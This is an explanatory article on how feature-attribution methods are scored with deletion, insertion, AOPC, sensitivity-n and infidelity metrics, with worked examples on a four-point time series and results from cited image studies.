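# Deletion, insertion, infidelity and sensitivity: scoring feature attributions on images and time series

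## Attributions, faithfulness, and how images differ from time series

A feature attribution assigns each part of an input a number for how much that part mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and software displays the numbers as a heatmap over the picture. For a time series, a sequence of measurements in time order such as a heart trace or hourly electricity demand, the parts are usually single moments. Engineers want attributions because a large neural network's outputs come without explanations. For example, a hospital that runs a model on chest scans may want to know whether the output depends on the lung or on a marker in the corner of the film.

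Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods, which often contradict one another, so they needed scores to grade the attributions themselves. Deletion, insertion and infidelity alter the input and compare the change in the model's output with what the attribution implies. Max-sensitivity measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. These scores were developed mainly on images and later applied to time series, where it is much less clear how to alter the input sensibly.

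### What the numbers mean

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), define the attribution for a model f at an input x = (x1, …, xn), relative to a reference input x′, as a vector (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of feature i to f(x). For a classifier, the model score f(x) is usually the probability of the predicted class, or else its logit, the raw value the network computes before converting its outputs into probabilities. The choice can matter because the probability of a class can rise just because the logits of other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), used logits for that reason when they generated images typical of a class.

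The definition needs a reference because a pixel's contribution is how much the score would differ without it. A network built for 50,000 pixels cannot run on 49,999, so a removed pixel needs a substitute, called the replacement value or baseline. Common choices are zero (a black pixel), the average over the dataset, random noise and the pixel's value in a blurred copy of the image, and each gives "absent" a different meaning.

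### Ten methods

Gradient saliency, which Simonyan and colleagues applied to image networks, takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot. The method needs only one backward pass through the network, but a well-known problem is that it can miss inputs the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so saliency assigns x no importance even though x is the only input.

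Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance, xi − x′i. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. An average of 1/2 times a distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the entire change in f. Integrated Gradients attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′).

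SmoothGrad (Smilkov et al., 2017) averages the saliency maps of many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added, which removes much of the speckle. Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also sends a gradient backward, but discards negative values at every ReLU.

Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The method passes the score back through the network to the input, dividing it among the units of each layer while keeping the total constant. DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), propagates differences from a reference state that the user picks, so it can assign credit where the gradient is zero. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients at the network's last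 convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of important regions.

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP can work from the model's outputs alone. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the score. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, typically linear, to the results. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), uses the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in score when a feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. KernelSHAP is a common way to estimate these averages by regression.

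### Why two methods disagree

Two attribution methods can give different results without either containing a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x1, x2), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), for which the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to x1, because x1 is always the smaller value along the straight line from baseline to input. A Shapley calculation changes the variables from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. Changing the first leaves the minimum at 0 and changing the second raises it to 1, so the second gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each variable gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

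The replacement value is another source of conflict. Integrated Gradients multiplies by xi − x′i, so with a black baseline every black pixel receives zero, however much the model depends on it. With a grey baseline, the same pixel can receive a nonzero attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace most disagreements to such choices: how a method represents absence, what it compares the input with, what path it follows between the two, which altered inputs it samples and what quantity it passes back through the network.

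Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. On images, the rankings by Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001, while those by LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of about 0.90. The design of the methods helps explain this contrast. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked whole patches of the image and fit similar regressions, whereas the gradient methods ranked individual pixels. Integrated Gradients also multiplies gradients by the input's distance from the baseline, which SmoothGrad does not do.

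Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between attribution methods is informative about the model only when the methods share their underlying choices. That seems right, but it does little to help someone who has two conflicting heatmaps and must act on one. In an online study by Krishna and colleagues, participants in 86% of responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

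### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap that looks right may not accurately reflect what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's behavior. People can judge plausibility by looking at a heatmap, but to judge faithfulness that way they would already have to know how the model works, in which case they would not need the explanation.

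Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations help users without being faithful to the model. It highlights random content words when a text model is correct and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights that look sensible and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning. Guided Backpropagation is close to a real example. *Striving for Simplicity* reported that the method produced cleaner pictures than an earlier technique, but Sarpong and Commey cite later experiments in which its maps looked much the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

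Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An attribution reduces a complicated function to one number per feature, so it inevitably loses some information. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that evaluators should ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input, rather than look for a single counterexample.

### Why evaluators alter the input

On real data, we usually can't measure faithfulness by comparing an attribution with the correct one, because we don't have the correct one. Annotators can draw a box around the object in a photograph, but the box only records where the object is, and a model may legitimately depend on the object's surroundings. In one image from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients highlighted the leaf under a butterfly as well as the butterfly. Even when the whole function is known, as in the min(x1, x2) case, the correct division of credit is still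 open to argument.

Sundararajan and colleagues responded by proposing axioms that any attribution should satisfy, such as that a variable the function ignores must get zero. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that only Integrated Gradients satisfied the axioms, and they prove its uniqueness under four different sets of axioms. These proofs justify the method only to users who accept the axioms.

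Most evaluators therefore test attributions by experiment. If a heatmap ranks a dog's ear above the grass, erasing the ear should lower the "dog" score more than erasing the grass, and anyone with access to the model can check this. Many attribution methods also work by removing features. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) count 26 methods that simulate removal by inserting neutral values, averaging over a range of possible values, or training separate models without the feature. An evaluation that removes features exactly as one of these methods does will probably favor that method.

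The main weakness of the experiment is that erasing part of an input makes it off-distribution, meaning unlike the data the network trained on. When a grey hole replaces the ear in a photograph, the score may fall because the ear is missing or because the network handles grey holes badly, and the fall looks the same either way. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, reporting that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution.

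### What changes with a time series

Neighbouring values in images and time series are often redundant. Adjacent pixels resemble each other, and a temperature reading at 10:01 is nearly the same as the one at 10:00. If an evaluator erases one value, the model can often get the same information from the value beside it, so the score hardly changes even when the region is important. Methods for time series therefore often treat a segment, a run of neighbouring time points, as one feature, which *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes as typical.

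The order of values in a time series makes it harder to choose a replacement value. Suppose monthly sales climb steadily from 100 in January to 200 in December, and an evaluator replaces the January figure with the yearly mean of 150. Although 150 is ordinary for the year, it is far too high for January, and the series now starts with a sudden drop that never happened. Cyclical data has the same problem because what counts as normal depends on the phase, or position within the cycle. In summer, 15 degrees is a normal temperature at dawn but unusual in mid-afternoon. García-García and Hidalgo (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, list dependence between successive values, drifting statistics and seasonality among the properties that can make standard explanation techniques unreliable.

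A small shift in phase can also produce a large distance between two series. If the spike in (0, 0, 5, 0) arrives one step early, the series becomes (0, 5, 0, 0). A person would see the same event with slightly different timing, but the Euclidean distance between the two series is √50 ≈ 7.1, while the original is only 5 from a flat line of zeros. By that measure, deleting the spike is a smaller change than moving it. Shifting a photograph by one pixel causes similar jumps along its edges, but a photograph's label seldom depends on exact position, whereas the label of a series may well depend on timing.

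Zero is a particularly risky baseline for time series because its meaning depends on the data. In a rainfall record, it is an ordinary dry day. In a heart-rate record, it means a loose sensor or a dying patient. If engineers have rescaled the series to an average of zero, it means a typical value. Yet Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023) report in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* that the baseline for Integrated Gradients is usually all zeros or the mean of the inputs. Units also matter when a series has several channels, or variables recorded together. The three colour channels of an image share one scale, but a patient record may hold a body temperature of 37 °C beside a blood pressure of 120. Adding 1 to each produces a fever in the first channel and a negligible change in the second.

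Finally, people are poor at reading heatmaps on line plots. Anyone can see when a heatmap on a picture of a dog highlights the grass, which is a quick check, though only of plausibility. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, argue that even domain experts struggle to make that judgement about a time series. Of the 31 explanation methods in their summary table, 19 came with no evaluation of the explanations. Numerical scores therefore matter more for time series than for images, but the alterations they rely on are harder to get right.

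### Tasks, data and a four-point example

Most of the evidence about time series concerns classification, in which a model assigns one label to a whole series, such as "normal" or "abnormal" for a heartbeat. The model score is then a class probability or logit, as it is for images. A forecasting model predicts a value for each future step, in the units of the series, so the evaluator has to decide which of those values to explain.

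Experimenters often take their classification data from the UCR/UEA archive, a public collection of labelled series named after the University of California, Riverside, and the University of East Anglia. Series in the UCR part have one variable, and those in the UEA part have several. Rojat and colleagues describe the UCR datasets as a common testing ground and mention one study that used just over 80 of them. The labels give the class of each series but generally don't mark which time points determine it.

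A series of four points is short enough to score by hand. Let x = (1, 2, 2, 1), and let the model score be

f(x) = 0.1·x1 + 0.4·max(x2, x3) + 0.1·x4.

Then f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1, and replacing every point with zero gives f(0) = 0. Points 2 and 3 carry the same information because the model uses only the larger of the two, and here they are equal.

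## How deletion and insertion scores are computed

Deletion and insertion scores developed from an experiment on handwritten digits in Bach and colleagues' paper on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). To check whether pixels with high attributions affected the network's output, they changed pixels in order of attribution and recorded the model score as they went. Later researchers kept this procedure but disagreed about what to replace the pixels with, how much of the image to change and how to turn the resulting curve into one number.

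### Flipping pixels

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 images in which nearly every pixel is close to pure black or white. Bach and colleagues coded white as −1 and black as 1, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying it by −1. In some runs they flipped the pixels with the highest attributions first, and in others those with attributions closest to zero. On average over all ten digits, flipping the high-attribution pixels made the score for the correct digit fall quickly, until the network predicted another digit. The score fell much more slowly when they flipped the near-zero pixels. In their worked examples, they flipped 1% of the pixels (about eight) at a time and stopped when the predicted label changed.

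Flipping a pixel can add information as well as erase it. The blank space on the left of a 3 is evidence that it isn't an 8, so LRP gives those blank pixels high attributions, and flipping them draws in the missing strokes. Bach and colleagues found that this turned threes into eights, so part of the fall in the score for "3" came from new evidence for "8". Most pixels in a photograph have no natural opposite, so Bach and colleagues expected that photographs might need masks suited to their content. They noted that a grey box hides a flower well but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

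### Damaging regions of photographs

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the test to colour photographs. They treat a heatmap as an ordered list of image locations r1, r2, …, rL, from most to least relevant, and use a function g that destroys the information around one location. The "most relevant first" procedure, or MoRF, is

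x⁽⁰⁾ = x

x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rk) for k = 1, …, L.

Each step starts from the image that the previous step left behind, so the damage accumulates. Plotting the score f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) against k gives the perturbation curve, which should drop early if the heatmap ranks the locations well. Samek and colleagues summarise it by the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], summing over k = 0, …, L.

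AOPC is the average drop in score over all images in the dataset, so higher is better. It depends only on the order in which the heatmap ranks the regions. If one heatmap assigns 90% of the credit to the top region and another assigns it 30%, the two get the same AOPC as long as they rank the regions identically.

Samek and colleagues also define the reverse procedure, "least relevant first" or LeRF, which replaces rk in the recursion with r(L+1−k). Here a good heatmap should keep the score high for as long as possible. The average gap between the two curves is the area between perturbation curves:

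ABPC = 1/(L+1) · Σ [f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ under LeRF) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾ under MoRF)].

This controls for a weakness of AOPC. If g damages the image so much that the score drops sharply whichever region is changed, AOPC will be high for any heatmap, but ABPC will stay small because both curves drop together.

They used ABPC to compare four versions of g on scene photographs, using LRP heatmaps: uniform random colours, random colours that match the statistics of natural images, the average colour at each location across the dataset, and blurring. Blurring barely worked, because the network could still classify the image after the most relevant regions had lost their detail. The average colour also lowered the score only gradually. Both kinds of random colours produced much larger gaps between the curves, and the main experiment used the uniform kind.

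### The comparison of three heatmaps

For that experiment, Samek and colleagues took 5,040 images from each of three datasets. SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes, while ILSVRC2012, part of the ImageNet collection, mostly shows objects. They replaced non-overlapping squares of 9 × 9 pixels with noise, each covering 0.157% of the image, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process 10 times to reduce the effect of chance in the noise. As a control, they also replaced squares in a random order. Noise anywhere in an image tends to lower the score, so an AOPC means little unless it is compared with the AOPC of a random ordering.

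The three methods compared were LRP, gradient saliency and deconvolution, an earlier technique from Zeiler and Fergus that projects a network's activations back onto the pixels. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution and then saliency. On SUN397, saliency did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues suggest this was because the network had been trained on a different dataset, MIT Places, which made its gradients less meaningful on SUN397 images. The advantage over random was largest on ILSVRC2012. In a photograph of one object, the background matters little, but a cluttered scene has evidence almost everywhere, so even a random order perturbs some of it.

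Several members of the team had invented LRP, which is a reason for caution. They argue that the test didn't favor their method, because damaging regions in order doesn't depend on LRP's conservation rule, which requires attributions to add up to the score. That seems right, but the test does suit some methods better than others, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and the experiment replaces whole squares with noise. Saliency's poor result shows that gradients are bad at predicting the effect of removal, but they may still describe tiny changes accurately.

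### The deletion and insertion algorithms

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two scores under their present names. Both need only the model's outputs, an importance map and a choice of N, the number of pixels to change per step. The deletion score works as follows:

1. Record the probability of the predicted class on the intact image.
2. Set the N most important remaining pixels to zero and record the probability again.
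3. Repeat step 2 until every pixel is zero.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve. Lower is better.

The insertion score runs in the other direction:

1. Blur the whole image heavily and record the probability of the class.
2. Restore the N most important remaining pixels to their original values and record the probability again.
3. Repeat step 2 until the original image is back.
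4. Compute the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels restored. Higher is better.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the deletion area equals the original score minus AOPC, the average drop in score, provided both use the same weights. In practice the two measures differ because Petsiuk and colleagues remove the entire image rather than 15.7% of it, and fill the removed regions with a constant instead of noise.

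If deletion and insertion use the same replacement value, the insertion score equals the area under the LeRF curve, because restoring the most important pixels first produces the same images as removing the least important pixels first, in reverse order. For this reason, *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) reports only MoRF and LeRF and treats insertion and deletion as transformations of them. The equivalence does not hold for the original algorithms, because deletion replaces pixels with a constant while insertion restores them onto a blurred image.

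Petsiuk and colleagues avoided blurring for deletion because deletion should destroy evidence as fast as possible. A small blurred patch leaves enough coarse information for a good classifier to fill in the rest from the surroundings, a weakness Samek and colleagues had also found. Insertion uses a blurred canvas because a blank one can create evidence. If the first pixels restored happen to form an oval, the network may classify the image as a balloon. This is less likely on a blurred canvas, where the restored patch has no sharp outline. Neither replacement produces realistic images, which became the main objection to both scores.

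Petsiuk and colleagues also report that starting from a blurred image gave higher insertion scores for every method they tried, but this doesn't always happen. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) scored three kinds of heatmap from their own network with both starting images. The blurred start raised all three insertion scores on ImageNet and lowered all three on a dataset of cats and dogs.

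### Early results on ImageNet

The RISE paper also proposed an attribution method called RISE. It darkens random combinations of pixels, runs the model on each masked image and gives each pixel the average class probability over the masks that leave it visible. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per image. RISE had better deletion and insertion scores than LIME, Grad-CAM and a sliding-window version of occlusion.

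*POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) later scored some of the same methods on the same type of network. It used 2,000 ImageNet images and a blurred replacement for both scores, changing 224 pixels in each of 224 steps.

| Method (ResNet50) | Deletion, 2018 | Insertion, 2018 | Deletion, 2022 | Insertion, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | – | – |
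| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 0.1421 | 0.6618 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | – | – | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The 2018 figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the comparison favored RISE because both RISE and the deletion score set pixels to zero and track the class probability. RISE still led Grad-CAM in 2022, when pixels were blurred instead of set to zero, but RISE's deletion score more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.28. A deletion score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the replacement value.

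Englebert and colleagues tested 16 methods on ResNet50, and Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score but the second-worst insertion score. They argue that removing the pixels that gradient methods pick out can lower the output even when those pixels alone are not enough to support the prediction.

### The four-point example

The earlier series x = (1, 2, 2, 1), with f(x) = 0.1·x1 + 0.4·max(x2, x3) + 0.1·x4, shows how deletion and insertion can disagree. Points 2 and 3 jointly account for 0.8 of the score. One reasonable attribution splits this equally, giving (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), which is also the Shapley attribution for a zero baseline. With ties broken from left to right, it ranks the points 2, 3, 1, 4. Another attribution assigns all 0.8 to point 2, since point 3 adds nothing once point 2 is present. This gives (0.1, 0.8, 0, 0.1) and the order 2, 1, 4, 3. Both attributions sum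 to f(x) = 1.

With zero as the replacement value for both scores and one point per step, the curves are:

| Points changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, order 2, 3, 1, 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Deletion, order 2, 1, 4, 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Insertion, order 2, 3, 1, 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Insertion, order 2, 1, 4, 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

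The areas are computed with the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring values with straight lines. Each step is 1/4 wide, and its area is that width times the average of the values at its two ends. For deletion with the order 2, 3, 1, 4, the averages are 1, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05, so the total area is 1.8/4 = 0.45.

The order 2, 3, 1, 4 scores better on deletion (0.45 against 0.80), while the order 2, 1, 4, 3 scores better on insertion (0.80 against 0.75). The metrics favor different orders because points 2 and 3 are redundant. Deleting point 2 alone changes nothing, because point 3 still supplies the maximum. The score collapses only when both are gone, so ranking them together at the top gives the better deletion result. When the series is built up from zeros, point 2 alone restores the full 0.8, so point 3 adds nothing after it and is best ranked last.

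None of the 24 possible orders of four points scores worse on deletion or better on insertion than 2, 1, 4, 3. As with min(x1, x2), neither attribution is wrong about f. They differ in whether they assign importance to a spare copy of some information.

Context can create the reverse pattern. Englebert and colleagues observed that removing the background from a photograph may weaken the prediction even though the background alone does little to produce it. They conclude that a single map can't properly reflect both kinds of importance. They still propose a combined score, insertion minus deletion, which is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves when both use the same replacement. In the four-point example, this gives 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 for the order 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 for the order 2, 1, 4, 3. Someone who saw only the combined score would think the first order was clearly better,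 and would not learn that the second has the higher insertion score.

### Choices that change the number

The formula for the average also varies. For the order 2, 3, 1, 4, the drops in score are 0, 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so Samek's AOPC is 2.7/5 = 0.54. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the intact input and divides by the number of features, which gives 2.7/4 = 0.675. The trapezoid rule gives 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. These differences are negligible over thousands of steps but large when the input has only a few segments.

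**Step size.** With the same model and attributions, removing two points at a time instead of one lowers the deletion scores from 0.45 and 0.80 to 0.35 and 0.70. Inserting two at a time lowers the insertion scores from 0.75 and 0.80 to 0.65 and 0.70. Coarse steps also ignore the ranking within each step, so they can't distinguish attributions that differ only there. Fine steps take more computation because each one needs another run of the model. Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation for two configurations.

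Samek and colleagues stopped deleting at 15.7% of the image because they cared about the most relevant regions, not how a heatmap sorts the irrelevant ones. *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation* (2020) set the limit at 5%. Stopping early avoids the most heavily damaged images, but it can miss redundancy. In the four-point example, both orders leave the score at 1 after one deletion, so an evaluator who stopped there would call them equal, although their scores differ after the second deletion.

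**Probability or logit.** Petsiuk and colleagues plotted probabilities, while Samek and colleagues used the output of the last linear layer (the logit) when they compared replacements. The two can produce very different curves. In a two-class model where the logit is the log-odds of the predicted class, a fall in the logit from 6 to 3 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953, while a further fall from 3 to 0 lowers it to 0.5. A probability curve can therefore stay nearly flat while half the evidence for the class is removed, so the features removed next appear responsible for nearly all of the drop.

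Logits can be negative, which complicates the removal order. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) applies AOPC to a model of electrical recordings from the brain, where the sign of the output determines the decision. When the output is negative, the evaluation removes the channels with the most negative attributions first, because removing the most positive ones would strengthen the decision instead of weakening it.

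**Normalising the curve.** Some networks give systematically higher probabilities than others, which distorts comparisons between them. Suppose that, after removing none, half and all of the pixels, network A has average probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and network B has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Their deletion scores are 0.50 and 0.30, so B's attributions look much better, although both curves fall in a straight line. Jeanneret and colleagues handle this by rescaling the average curve so that its maximum becomes 1 and its minimum 0 before they compute the area:

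nAUC = (AUC − min) / (max − min).

Both networks then get 0.5. One drawback is that each curve is rescaled by its own maximum and minimum. If removing pixels in one order briefly raises the probability above its starting value, that curve is rescaled differently from the others, even on the same network.

The approach also can't correct for differences in how models combine their inputs. Edin and colleagues give the example of two linear models of four features that both output 1 when every feature is 1. One has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights are the correct attributions for both models, but ranking the features by weight gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second concentrates more of its weight on one feature. Rescaling the curves doesn't change these scores, since both curves already run from 1 to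 0.

Interactions between features make the problem worse. For the model 0.7·(x1 OR x2) + 0.3·(x3 OR x4), AOPC lies between 0.325 and 0.6, whatever order the features are removed in. Replacing OR with AND changes the range to 0.65 to 0.925, so the worst attribution for the AND model scores higher than the best one for the OR model. Edin and colleagues found similar variation in real language models. On one dataset, the highest achievable AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They list eleven published studies that compared AOPC across models.

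Their remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order could achieve for the given model and input, and to report where the attribution falls between them:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, which is feasible for four features (24 orders), but twelve features have about 479 million orders. For longer inputs they use beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders at each step. Normalisation substantially changed the ranking of models in their experiments. It can't change which attribution scores best on a single input, because all of them get the same rescaling, but it can change the average over many inputs.

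Normalisation also doesn't make deletion and insertion scores favour the same order. In the four-point example, the order 2, 3, 1, 4 has normalised scores of 1 (perfect) on deletion and 0.86 on insertion, while the order 2, 1, 4, 3 has 0 on deletion and a perfect 1 on insertion.

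## How infidelity and max-sensitivity are defined, and what has been proved about them

Deletion and insertion scores depend only on how an attribution ranks the features, while infidelity also depends on the size of the value given to each feature. Infidelity treats the attribution as a prediction of how much the model's score will change when the input changes, and measures the error of that prediction. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) defined both infidelity and max-sensitivity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Their infidelity score generalises an earlier test that compares the sum of several features' attributions with the effect of removing those features together.

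### Sensitivity-n

The earlier test comes from Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They deleted pixels from a handwritten digit in the order ranked by occlusion, and in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients. Deleting occlusion's top pixels changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues argue that occlusion better describes each feature in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many features.

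To test this systematically, they defined a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

sum of ai over S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to 0).

Occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 because it computes each attribution by removing one feature. When n is the total number of features, sensitivity-n is the same as completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the whole change in the model's output from the baseline. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they studied can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature is not enough to describe how features interact.

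They therefore measured how close each method comes. For a given n, they drew 100 random sets of n features, computed both sides of the equation for each set, and correlated the two sides. In all their experiments, occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n grew, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large sets. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent results, because the network was nearly linear.

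The same reversal occurs in the four-point example, where x = (1, 2, 2, 1) and f(x) = 0.1·x1 + 0.4·max(x2, x3) + 0.1·x4. Occlusion gives (0.1, 0, 0, 0.1), since removing point 2 or point 3 alone changes nothing. The Shapley attribution is (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). When single points are removed, the correlation between the attributions and the true changes in f is 1 for occlusion and −1 for Shapley. Across the six pairs, the correlation between the summed attributions and the true changes is −0.68 for occlusion and 0.68 for Shapley.

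### The infidelity formula

Yeh and colleagues wanted one number instead of a separate correlation for each n, and they wanted to allow other changes besides setting features to zero. They define infidelity as

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[ (I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ].

Here Φ is the attribution and I is a perturbation, a vector that the evaluator draws at random from a distribution of their choice and subtracts from the input. The product I·Φ = I1Φ1 + … + InΦn is the change in score that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two over the random perturbations, so lower is better.

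Yeh and colleagues suggest several distributions for I:

- **Fixed baseline.** I = x − x0, which replaces the entire input with a baseline x0. A variant replaces only some of the features, as Ancona and colleagues did.
- **Noisy baseline.** I = x − (x0 + ε), where ε is random noise. This makes the score depend less on the exact baseline.
- **Square removal.** I removes a randomly placed square of pixels. Yeh and colleagues introduced it because neighbouring pixels are redundant. Their squares were 1 to 10 pixels wide on MNIST and 10 to 30 on ImageNet.

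For a time series, the natural counterpart of a square is a segment.

The formula multiplies each attribution by the size of the perturbation, so Φ must be in units of score per unit of input. Ancona and colleagues call such attributions local, and call those that already include the multiplication global. Their example is a model of future capital, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts put into two investments. The local attribution is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds far more capital in the second investment. If someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the global attribution is ($105,000, $10,000), so most of the capital comes from the first. Both attributions are correct, but using the global one in the formula would give a meaningless result.

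Captum, a software library for computing attributions, has a setting for this. According to Captum's *Metrics* page, users who score a global attribution should divide the perturbation by the input's distance from the baseline, so that a removed feature counts as 1 and an intact one as 0. The infidelity is then the squared error in the sensitivity-n equation, averaged over sets of features.

### Infidelity by hand

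The Shapley attribution (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) is global. Dividing it by x = (1, 2, 2, 1) gives the local version, (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1). The same division turns the attribution that gives all the shared credit to point 2 into (0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.1) and leaves occlusion at (0.1, 0, 0, 0.1).

Suppose the evaluator sets one randomly chosen point to zero. The true changes in score for the four points are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1. Occlusion predicts them exactly. The even split predicts 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for points 2 and 3, so its squared errors are 0, 0.16, 0.16 and 0, which average 0.08.

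Now suppose the evaluator treats points 2 and 3 as one segment and removes one of the blocks {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. The true changes are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Occlusion predicts no change for the middle block, so its infidelity is 0.64/3 = 0.213. The even split predicts the middle block's true change, 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

| Local attribution | Removing single points | Removing blocks {1}, {2, 3}, {4} |
|---|---|---|
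| (0.1, 0, 0, 0.1) | 0 | 0.213 |
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.08 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.4, 0, 0.1) | 0.16 | 0 |

Both columns use the same model, input and replacement value. The best attribution in the first column is the worst in the second only because the evaluator grouped two neighbouring points. Grouping also means that the block test can't distinguish the even split from the attribution that gives everything to point 2.

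### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

Infidelity is a mean squared error, so minimising it is a regression problem. Write Δ for the actual change f(x) − f(x − I). Setting the derivative with respect to Φ to zero gives E[I Iᵀ]·Φ = E[I·Δ], and if the matrix on the left is invertible, the best attribution is

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I·Δ].

This is ordinary linear regression of the output changes on the perturbations, without an intercept. Yeh and colleagues write it differently, replacing Δ with the product of I and the Integrated Gradients between x − I and x, and describe the result as a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. One NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* called the optimum "the straightforward solution of a quadratic minimization" and found the comparison with SmoothGrad vague. Most readers will probably find the regression view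 more useful.

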